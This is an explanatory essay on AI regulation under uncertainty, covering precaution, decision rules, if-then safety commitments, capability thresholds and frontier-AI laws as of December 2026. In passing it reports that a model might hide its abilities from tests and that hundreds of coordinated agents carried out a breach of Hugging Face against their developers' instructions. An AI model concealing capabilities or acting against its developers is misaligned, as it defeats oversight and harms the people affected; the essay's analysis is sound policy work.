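Harms without a precedent are the hardest to measure. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. They argue that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. But nine flights were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10% risk of disaster on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine safely. The warnings were also evidence, so the case supports using several kinds of evidence more than acting without any.

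Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of the people asking for more evidence. They report that five of the 2024 statement's 17 signatories had for-profit ties to the AI industry that it did not list. A note added later acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. These ties are a good reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't make its premises false. People without such ties also thought that scientists understood little about AI risk in 2024.

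Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process regulation goals, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

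The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, but they still differ on how much research should come before a process rule. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more rigorous research on which models a disclosure rule should cover. Casper and colleagues reply that if the government sets the threshold badly, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, which they consider a negligible drawback.

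### Are the comparisons with tobacco and oil fair?

Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess the origin of three quotations. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from Lofgren's letter. The quotations sound alike, but an honest sceptic and a dishonest one would use much the same words, so the resemblance can't show whether the evidence was really missing.

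Scientists had already established that smoking was harmful when the tobacco companies asked for more proof. As Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount, studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one from 1954 found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The companies' own research agreed. The US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link with cancer in 1964, a year before a doctor asked Congress to wait. Nobody had comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties in 2024.

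Climate change is a closer match, because the worst damage lay in the future and much of the evidence came from models. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. However, climate models rest on well-understood physics and scientists can check them against measured temperatures, while no model of an AI catastrophe has that kind of support.

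AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that several publicly warn that their own products could be extremely dangerous. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues stress that they do not attribute the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers. Still, a company that warns about future catastrophes can keep quiet about recent incidents.

The warnings were right in all of these historical cases. A fair comparison would also include cases where governments acted on weak evidence and were wrong, such as when fears about Iraq's weapons helped lead to war.

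*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tests a different claim about industry influence, that companies gain control of rules by swamping regulators with technical information. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. So there is little sign of companies swamping regulators through public comments, though they have other channels, such as lobbying. The result has less bearing on Casper and colleagues' complaint, because a company that withholds evidence might also cite little.

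### Easy to change early, hard to change late

The evidence dilemma resembles an older one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that it is or will be harmful and can still change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by the time they know more, people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

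Bommasani, Singer and colleagues give the internet as an example. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Academics were already discussing its security problems in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained after the incident and were still there when the network came into commercial use.

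The period in which AI is easy to change may be shorter than it was for earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to reach most households, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to the UN panel. Some decisions are also irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or see how people use them.

A technology can sometimes be regulated after it is in wide use. The US government required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt and despite opposition from the car industry. The change was easier because belts didn't interfere with the car's main use. A filter that blocks AI help with dangerous viruses is more like a seat belt than a redesign of the internet, since most people would never notice it. But the harm from cars was visible every year, and an AI catastrophe might come without such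 warnings.

Collingridge's remedy was corrigibility, a preference for decisions whose mistakes people can detect and correct. Genus and Stirling revisit his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, with the aim of making innovation more responsible and accountable. His reasoning also applies to laws, because rules acquire defenders too, including companies that have already paid to comply. Requiring strong evidence therefore makes most sense for rules that would be hard to repeal. A legislature can reasonably require less evidence for a rule with an expiry date or a scheduled review.

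### Proof and the cost of error

People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) explains this by arguing that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be very confident before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less confident that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wanted to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

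The danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is now called inductive risk, a term that Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* traces to the philosopher Carl Hempel. In the best-known reply to Rudner, Jeffrey argued in 1956 that the job of scientists is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them, and that other people decide what to do.

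The *International AI Safety Reports* follow a similar division of labour, but it works less well when scientists can't agree on the probabilities. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ so widely that whoever chooses which ones to give a minister influences the decision. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, agrees with Rudner that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and set the burden of proof accordingly.

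In AI policy, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. In a letter, Lofgren asked for evidence of danger before the state imposed new duties. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, added precautionary safeguards in 2025 because they lacked evidence of safety. The evidence at the time was too weak to prove either danger or safety, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

Rudner's principle doesn't always favour caution, because a mistaken restriction also does harm, for example by delaying a medicine. To use invented figures, suppose a ban would waste $100 billion if a danger turned out not to be real and save $900 billion if it did. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real is above 10%. A reporting duty that gave earlier warning might waste $100 million if the danger is not real and save $9.9 billion if it is, so it is worthwhile above 1%. The duty prevents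 far less harm than the ban, but weaker evidence can justify it because a mistake wastes much less money. People who can't agree on any probability need another way to decide.

### Matching the evidence to the measure

Casper and colleagues' distinction between process and substance fits this reasoning, as does Bommasani and colleagues' concern about highly committal policy. If the required evidence rises with the cost of a mistake and the difficulty of undoing it, the result is roughly this:

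| Measure | Cost if the danger is not real | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on tests and incidents | Paperwork, some loss of confidentiality | A plausible argument that severe harm is possible |
| Independent tests before release | Delay, outside access to valuable systems | Signs that developers' own tests miss dangers |
| Required safeguards, such as filters on biology | Legitimate users lose some help | Controlled studies that show uplift, or near misses |
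| Restrictions on releasing a particular model | Lost benefits while they last | Strong evidence about that model or the failure of its safeguards |
| Ban on a class of systems | Large lost benefits, hard to reverse | Strong evidence of severe danger that milder measures can't contain |

People who expect greater benefits from AI will ask for more evidence in every row. The order of the rows is less controversial, although some safeguards could be more burdensome than a short delay.

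A different approach is to decide based on how well a risk is documented. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) favours immediate safeguards against documented harms and monitoring with preset triggers for emerging risks. This is a reasonable default, but it would delay even a cheap and effective safeguard against an uncertain risk until a trigger was met.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues take no position for or against any particular law. They count simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, as well as observed harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. AI is a harder case, because nobody has a theory of how AI systems will behave that is as reliable as physicists' theory of nuclear explosions. But the example does show that requiring recorded harm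 before acting is too strict.

Since experts disagree about the severe risks, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues focus on measures that reveal information, such as public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and reports of harmful events. They describe the approach as "trust but verify". California's SB 53, which followed later in 2025, requires some of these measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, similarly calls on policymakers to establish more transparency and "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers.

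Some critics fear that disclosure rules will burden developers or lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. They also argue, convincingly, that if the information later persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working properly. Because full disclosure could help attackers or competitors, they suggest publishing redacted documents and giving the authorities complete ones.

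Making sure that the information is useful is harder. According to the UN panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in technology, so some reports may go to people who can't assess them. Evidence can also be out of date when it arrives. Developers had released stronger models before the results of the laboratory trial with novices came out.

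Reporting rules would therefore ease the dilemma without removing it, because a danger could still develop faster than anyone could study it. Governments can prepare by deciding in advance which findings would lead to which measures. The 2024 statement called for such a blueprint, so that people who disagree about the likelihood of a disaster could still agree on how to respond to particular capabilities or harms. Casper and colleagues found the proposed milestones, including the blueprint, "unworkably vague". A usable blueprint would have to specify the capabilities, the tests for them and who decides that a model has reached the threshold.

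## Choosing a policy when probabilities are unreliable

A government that has settled which findings should lead to which measures must still decide what to do today, usually with a poor estimate of how likely a disaster is. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing under such uncertainty, some of which need no probabilities.

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose a risk from AI is either small or severe, and nobody yet knows which. The government can wait, prepare measures that take effect only if specified warning signs (triggers) appear, or impose strict limits on AI now. The table gives the total loss in each case, in billions of dollars, including the harm from AI, the cost of the policy and the value of lost benefits.

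| Policy (invented figures) | Loss if the risk is small | Loss if the risk is severe |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 |
| Prepare, with triggers | 10 | 200 |
| Strict limits now | 60 | 50 |

Strict limits sacrifice slightly less value if the risk is severe, because the AI they hold back would have been worth less. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. This rule doesn't rule out any policy in this example, because each policy does better than each of the others in one of the two columns.

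### Expected value

The expected loss of a policy is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If the severe case has a 10% chance, the expected loss is 100 for waiting, 59 for strict limits and 29 for preparing, so preparing is best. For any probability p of the severe case, the expected losses are 1,000p for waiting, 10 + 190p for preparing and 60 − 10p for strict limits. Waiting and preparing have equal expected losses when p is 10/810, or about 1.2%. Preparing and strict limits have equal expected losses when p is 50/200, or 25%. Between those two probabilities, preparing is best.

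The government therefore needs only a rough probability. Estimates of 2% and 20% justify the same policy, although estimates of 0.5% and 5% justify different ones. Checking whether a conclusion holds when the assumptions change is called sensitivity analysis. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine the climate and the economy, it is the most common way to handle deep uncertainty, in which people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities or agree on them.

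In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defended the use of personal probabilities, which express one person's degree of confidence. But he admitted that an "aura of vagueness" surrounds many of them, and that he was sometimes too unsure of his own figure to act on it.

A more serious objection is that tiny chances of vast harm can outweigh everything else. Suppose someone argues that the severe case could mean human extinction, and raises the loss assigned to waiting from 1,000 to 10 million. Preparing then beats waiting if the chance exceeds one in a million. If the loss is a thousand times larger again, a chance above one in a billion is enough. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for an event without precedent, so the size of the imagined loss determines the choice. Someone who imagines a vast benefit from AI could use the same arithmetic to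 argue against any limits.

One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But a society that ignored a million independent risks of about that size would have a roughly 63% chance of suffering at least one of the disasters. Another remedy is to cap the badness assigned to any loss, but then two disasters above the cap count as equally bad even if one kills ten times as many people.

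The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a middle position in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He thinks it is worth spending a lot to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, but not a huge sum on a one-in-a-billion chance unless the harm would be catastrophic. He also points out that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% risk of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from that risk is only $19.80. A government that shares this attitude can treat a loss twice as large as more than twice as bad. It would then act at lower probabilities than the expected monetary loss alone would justify, but it would still need estimates of those probabilities.

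### The precautionary principle

Weak versions of the precautionary principle require only that uncertainty not be used as an excuse for doing nothing. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein considers this close to a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. Nearly a fifth of Americans once agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

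In the invented example, the weak principle defeats the argument that the government should wait because nobody has proved that the risk is severe. Its main weakness is that it can't help the government choose between preparing and strict limits, because judging what is "cost-effective" requires some other rule for comparing costs.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. Scientists, officials, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when cause and effect have not been established, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Delegates at a European conference on the seas went further, holding that if the worst case was serious enough, a small amount of doubt about an activity's safety was sufficient reason to stop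 it. In the example, such versions seem to call for strict limits, since no developer can prove that the risk is small.

Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including strict limits. Long tests before a medicine goes on sale protect patients from harmful drugs, but some patients die waiting for a good one. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer. Similarly, a limit that keeps an AI model from helping with dangerous viruses may delay a vaccine, and a limit on its hacking ability may keep defenders from finding flaws before attackers do, so a regulator can't prove that these limits are safe either.

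Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some risks and overlook others, often those that come to mind less easily. This would explain why governments are cautious about different things. For example, Europeans have taken more precautions than Americans against hormones in beef, and Americans have taken more against mad cow disease.

A defender of the principle could reply that the Wingspread group put the burden of proof on people who propose activities, and that a regulation is not an activity in that sense. The principle then gives an answer, but only by ignoring the harm that regulation does. The European Commission's 2000 guidance avoids this by asking officials to examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. That is sensible, but it is much closer to ordinary weighing of costs and benefits than to the Wingspread declaration.

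### Minimising the worst loss

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule that needs no probabilities and presented it as part of a general theory of decisions in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The decision-maker finds the worst possible loss for each option, then chooses the option whose worst loss is smallest. In the example, the worst losses are 1,000 for waiting, 200 for preparing and 60 for strict limits, so the government would impose strict limits. Savage reports that Wald never really argued for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some people.

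Wald's rule, which selects the policy with the best worst case, is most appealing when people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. Knight called this uncertainty. *‘We simply do not know’* raises the question of how to respond if AI creates a risk of catastrophe that is uncertain in this sense. Wald's rule is a reasonable answer if the worst case is terrible and avoiding it requires giving up little, but it is much harder to defend if that means giving up large benefits.

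Savage's main objection to the rule of minimising the worst loss was that people who follow it can ignore evidence. He imagined someone who suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it isn't. Under the rule, the owner has to throw the ladder away, whatever any test suggests.

Similarly, suppose the government in the AI example can get a free test that identifies the true case 90% of the time. It could impose strict limits if the test gives a warning and prepare if it doesn't. If the risk is severe, the average loss from this plan is 65 (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200). The loss from strict limits is never more than 60, so a government that followed Wald's rule would impose them regardless of the result. Yet if the risk is small, using the test would reduce the average loss from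 60 to 15.

### Minimising the largest regret

Savage proposed a different measure, now called regret, which he also discussed in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is the difference between the loss someone suffers and the smallest loss they could have had if they had known the truth. His rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Policy (invented figures) | Regret if the risk is small | Regret if the risk is severe | Largest regret |
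|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Prepare, with triggers | 10 | 150 | 150 |
| Strict limits now | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Savage's rule also leads to strict limits, but for a different reason, and evidence has a different effect. The free test lowers the largest average regret from 60 to 15, so a government following the rule would use it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes decisions based on the worst loss as often too conservative, and those based on regret as less so. Minimising the largest regret can still favour strong action. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), researchers built 100 versions of a climate and economic model from published work and looked for the policy that kept the largest regret across them as small as possible. As the title indicates, this favoured faster cuts in emissions.

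Savage recognised two serious problems with his rule. One is that, like Wald's, it ignores what people do know about probabilities. His example was an even-money bet that the petrol engine in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone applying the rule strictly would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though betting against obsolescence was clearly a sound investment.

The other problem, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out, is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Savage compared this to a customer who asks the butcher for duck instead of chicken on hearing that there is goose. Suppose a lobbyist proposes a fourth policy, a subsidy for faster AI development that would gain 100 if the risk is small and lose 2,000 if it is severe. The government would never choose the subsidy, because its regret could reach 1,950.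 But the possible gain of 100 raises the largest regret for strict limits from 60 to 160. The largest regret for preparing stays at 150, so the government would now choose preparing.

Savage therefore treated his rule as a rule of thumb. He would accept it when the largest regret is small compared with what the alternatives put at stake, because then nobody who follows it can make a very bad mistake.

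He also adapted it for groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities, such as a jury. Each member works out how much worse each option looks than their own favourite, and the group picks the option whose largest gap for any member is smallest. Suppose a sceptic gives the severe case a probability of 0.5% and a worrier gives it 40%. By their own estimates, preparing is about 6 worse than waiting for the sceptic and 30 worse than strict limits for the worrier. Waiting would be 344 worse than strict limits for the worrier, and strict limits would be 55 worse than waiting for the sceptic. They could therefore settle on preparing, where the largest gap is 30, without either changing their estimate.

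Savage called this version "flagrantly undemocratic" because it ignores how many people hold each opinion. If one member put the severe case at 90%, the group would have to choose strict limits, even if fifty others agreed with the sceptic. Members could also exaggerate their views to get their way.

### What strict limits cost

So far, strict limits have been the best choice under both rules that don't use probabilities. That result depends on the limits' losses being low. Suppose the limits block much more useful work than expected, and their losses rise from 60 and 50 to 300 and 100.

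| Policy (invented figures) | Loss if small | Loss if severe | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Prepare, with triggers | 10 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Strict limits now | 300 | 100 | 300 | 300 |

Both rules now lead to preparing. The danger itself is the same, but strict limits now have the highest expected value only if the chance of the severe case is above about 74%, up from 25%.

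The two rules can lead to different policies. Suppose the loss under limits is still 50 in the severe case but rises to 170 in the small one. A government that minimises its worst loss would impose limits, since 170 is less than the 200 it could lose by preparing. A government that minimises regret would prepare, since its largest regret would be 150, compared with 170 under limits. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

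The harm caused by restrictions therefore matters as much as the probability of disaster, and it is often easier to measure. A developer can count the ordinary biology questions that a filter blocks, but it can't estimate the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic by counting past cases. If a narrower filter, such as the one Anthropic adopted for Fable 5, still stops the dangerous requests, it is justified at a lower probability of disaster than the broader filter it replaced.

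### Robust decision-making

All the rules so far start from a finished table, but in practice people also disagree about its columns and figures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision-making for such cases. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the main forces are related, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them.

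*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a method that starts with a computer model generating hundreds to millions of possible futures. Analysts propose a policy and calculate its regret in each future, using the values of each group involved. The computer then searches for futures in which the policy does badly, and the analysts revise the policy and search again. They are looking for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in none. Such policies are often adaptive, meaning they change in a planned way as information arrives. The paper gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from rising too far.

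In the AI example, a search would soon find the weak point in preparing, which looks like a robust choice. The loss of 200 assumes that the triggers work. If the warning signs appear too late, the loss from preparing might be 900 in the severe case, nearly as much as from waiting. With a 10% chance of the severe case, preparing then beats strict limits only if the triggers would work at least 57% of the time. The government can investigate this more usefully than the overall probability, because it can run exercises to see whether officials would notice the signs and act on them.

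The main objection is that the result depends on which futures the analysts include. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't diverse enough, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. With AI, the worst outcome may be one that nobody has thought of. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the same point about decision theory in general, which deals with "known unknowns" but not unknown unknowns. The method also leaves room for judgement about what counts as doing "reasonably well". Adopting a policy that fails in a few of the futures means treating those futures as unimportant, but the analysts can at least show which ones they are, so other people can object.

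### What an answer would be worth

The same table shows how much it is worth to a government to learn more before it chooses. With a 10% chance of the severe case, its best option now is to prepare, at an expected loss of 29. If it knew which case was true, it would wait in the small case and impose strict limits in the severe one, for an expected loss of 5 (0.1 × 50). Knowing for certain is therefore worth 24. If finding out would add a loss of more than 24, the government should decide without it.

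| Chance of the severe case | Best policy now | Expected loss now | Expected loss with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Wait | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10% | Prepare | 29 | 5 | 24 |
| 25% | Prepare or strict limits | 57.5 | 12.5 | 45 |
| 90% | Strict limits | 51 | 45 | 6 |

The answer is most valuable at 25%, where the government finds it hard to choose between two policies. It has little value when one policy is clearly right, so high uncertainty doesn't always justify extensive research.

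Real studies give imperfect answers. At a 10% chance of the severe case, a test that is right 90% of the time would be worth about 9. A test that is right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because preparing would be best whether a warning raised that chance to about 14% or an all-clear lowered it to about 7%. Likewise, the laboratory trial with novices lowered forecasts of a large epidemic, but that matters to a government only if the change is enough to alter its policy.

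### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

It can be worthwhile to delay decisions that are hard to undo. The classic analysis, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considers whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A developer who waits can still build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If people will learn more about its value in the meantime, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD describes this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

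Suppose the severe case has a 30% chance. If the government had to make a permanent choice today, strict limits would be best, with an expected loss of 57. Suppose also that researchers will know the truth within a year, and that strict limits would be very hard to repeal. The government could spend 10 on preparation during the year and impose limits only if the risk proves severe. It would lose 10 in the small case and 60 in the severe one, for an expected loss of 25. Waiting is therefore worth 32. A perfect answer today would be worth 42. This is consistent with *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), which finds that the value of keeping an option open can't exceed the value of the information.

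But a disaster could happen during the year. If the risk is severe and there is more than about an 11% chance that the full loss of 1,000 occurs before the limits are in place, the government should impose them now. It should also hesitate less if it can easily lift the limits later, because a year of unnecessary limits would then lose only a fraction of the 60.

This reasoning can favour delaying either regulation or deployment, depending on which is harder to undo. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a few months of further testing may be worth the lost time. Laws can be hard to reverse too, and a research group that disbands because of a ban may never form again. The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the damage it is meant to prevent can be irreversible.

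Delay has this value only if it brings information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption often fails for AI because companies control much of the evidence. Some information also comes only from use, so a developer who delays a release delays what society can learn from it. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that some harm is inevitable as society learns about new applications of AI, and that regulation can't prevent harms that nobody could foresee.

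To be useful, a delay must also keep options open. If one developer withholds its model weights but a competitor publishes those of an equally capable model, the first developer has gained very little. A limited release that the developer can withdraw is often better than a full release or none, because people learn from real use before the developer makes a choice it cannot reverse.

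## Rules triggered by evidence and rules that produce it

A policy of preparing now and acting on warning signs works only if someone has decided in advance what the signs are and what will follow. An if-then commitment does this. It is a promise to take a specified measure if a specified capability or event appears. Leading AI companies have put such promises into safety frameworks, documents that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Legislators have instead mostly written rules that make developers test, report and give outsiders access, so that somebody would notice a warning sign.

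### The parts of an if-then commitment

To write a commitment, a company or government names a danger and picks an observable sign that it is getting closer. It then specifies the level at which it will act, the measure it will take, and who judges whether a model has reached that level. Anthropic's September 2026 decision about its model Mythos 5.1 had all of these parts.

| Part | Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 |
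|---|---|
| Danger | Someone uses the model to make a biological or chemical weapon |
| Observable sign | Mostly the judgement of experts who probed the model for advice |
| Lower threshold | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
| Higher threshold | The model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| Measure | Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests |
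| Who checks | Anthropic itself, with an outside review |

Anthropic placed the model between the two thresholds, so it needed safeguards. But words such as "meaningfully" and "replace" leave the experts a lot of room for judgment, so two careful panels could easily put the same model on different sides of a threshold.

A numerical threshold would leave less room for interpretation, but someone has to be able to measure it. Suppose a company promised to add safeguards once AI doubled a novice's chance of completing the laboratory steps for making a virus. Even the trial with 153 novices was too small to detect a doubling reliably. The company would therefore also need to specify what it would do if the test were inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI cautiously treated models as having crossed the threshold when they could not rule it out. A company that treated an inconclusive result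 as a pass could meet its commitment by running weak tests.

### How a threshold can miss the danger

Models improve between tests. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs another three months to build the safeguards. If ability doubles every four months, the fastest rate that the UN panel cites for software tasks, it could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before the safeguards are ready. To have them ready in time, the developer would have to set the trigger at about 35% of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every seven months, the trigger could be about 55%.

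That calculation needs a scale, and most dangers don't have one. Nobody can say what 35% of the ability to help with a biological weapon would look like. The test may also fail to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, especially if the model can hide what it can do.

Several small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them meeting a trigger. Suppose the danger is the product of three factors, such as skill, persistence and the number of agents working as a team, and the company has promised to act if any one of them doubles. If each rises by 50%, no trigger is met, but the danger is about 3.4 times as great. The breach of Hugging Face was somewhat like this, because hundreds of persistent agents worked together. Few frameworks test for combined increases. A company could at least promise a new review whenever several of its measures rise together.

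Governments often use computing power as the trigger, since developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and no model can fake it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 and includes the computation used for later fine-tuning. Neither figure counts the computation a model uses when it answers, so these thresholds are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though they are a reasonable way to decide which developers to examine.

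Thresholds based on money have gaps too. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train. An operator offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company's newest model has no revenue from the previous year, and a model for internal use earns nothing from customers.

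### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company that sets its own threshold can move it. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in its earlier policies to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough first. In February 2026 it adopted a new policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

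That may well be true, but it was also true when Anthropic made the original promise. A commitment is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes a burden. If the company can drop it for that reason, outsiders can't plan around it.

OpenAI made its changes after the breach. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and was creating a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The framework would fill a gap, since thresholds for what a model can do give little information about what it is inclined to do.

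Companies sometimes make sacrifices that no threshold requires. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. His announcement, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. He did not say that the model had met a trigger. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a published policy would be, because it set back the company's own work. But outsiders could not have predicted it, and they would have no basis for objecting if the next delay were two weeks or none.

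Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on choices that developers and societies make. He wants the law to require some of the same steps from all developers, including risk assessments before training, independent tests that could lead a government to block a model, and evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and he considers even its best practice "woefully inadequate". A law with the same thresholds would at least stop a company from changing them alone.

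### The law in December 2026

Rules for frontier models are in force in the European Union and California, and New York's are about to take effect. All three sets include duties that apply before any harm occurs, as well as duties to report incidents.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Before any harm | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
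| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report within 72 hours |

The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The safety chapter's deadlines for a first report on an incident range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds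 of harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million. The Californian law therefore depends much more on publicity and on companies' wish to be seen complying.

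According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California leaves each company to write its own framework, but the framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the protection of unreleased model weights and incident response. The company must also review it every year. A large developer can still weaken its commitments, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

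Large developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This matters because the main model in the breach of Hugging Face was never meant for release. Employees who report certain risks or violations have legal protection, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They may be the only source of information about a danger that a company has decided not to write down.

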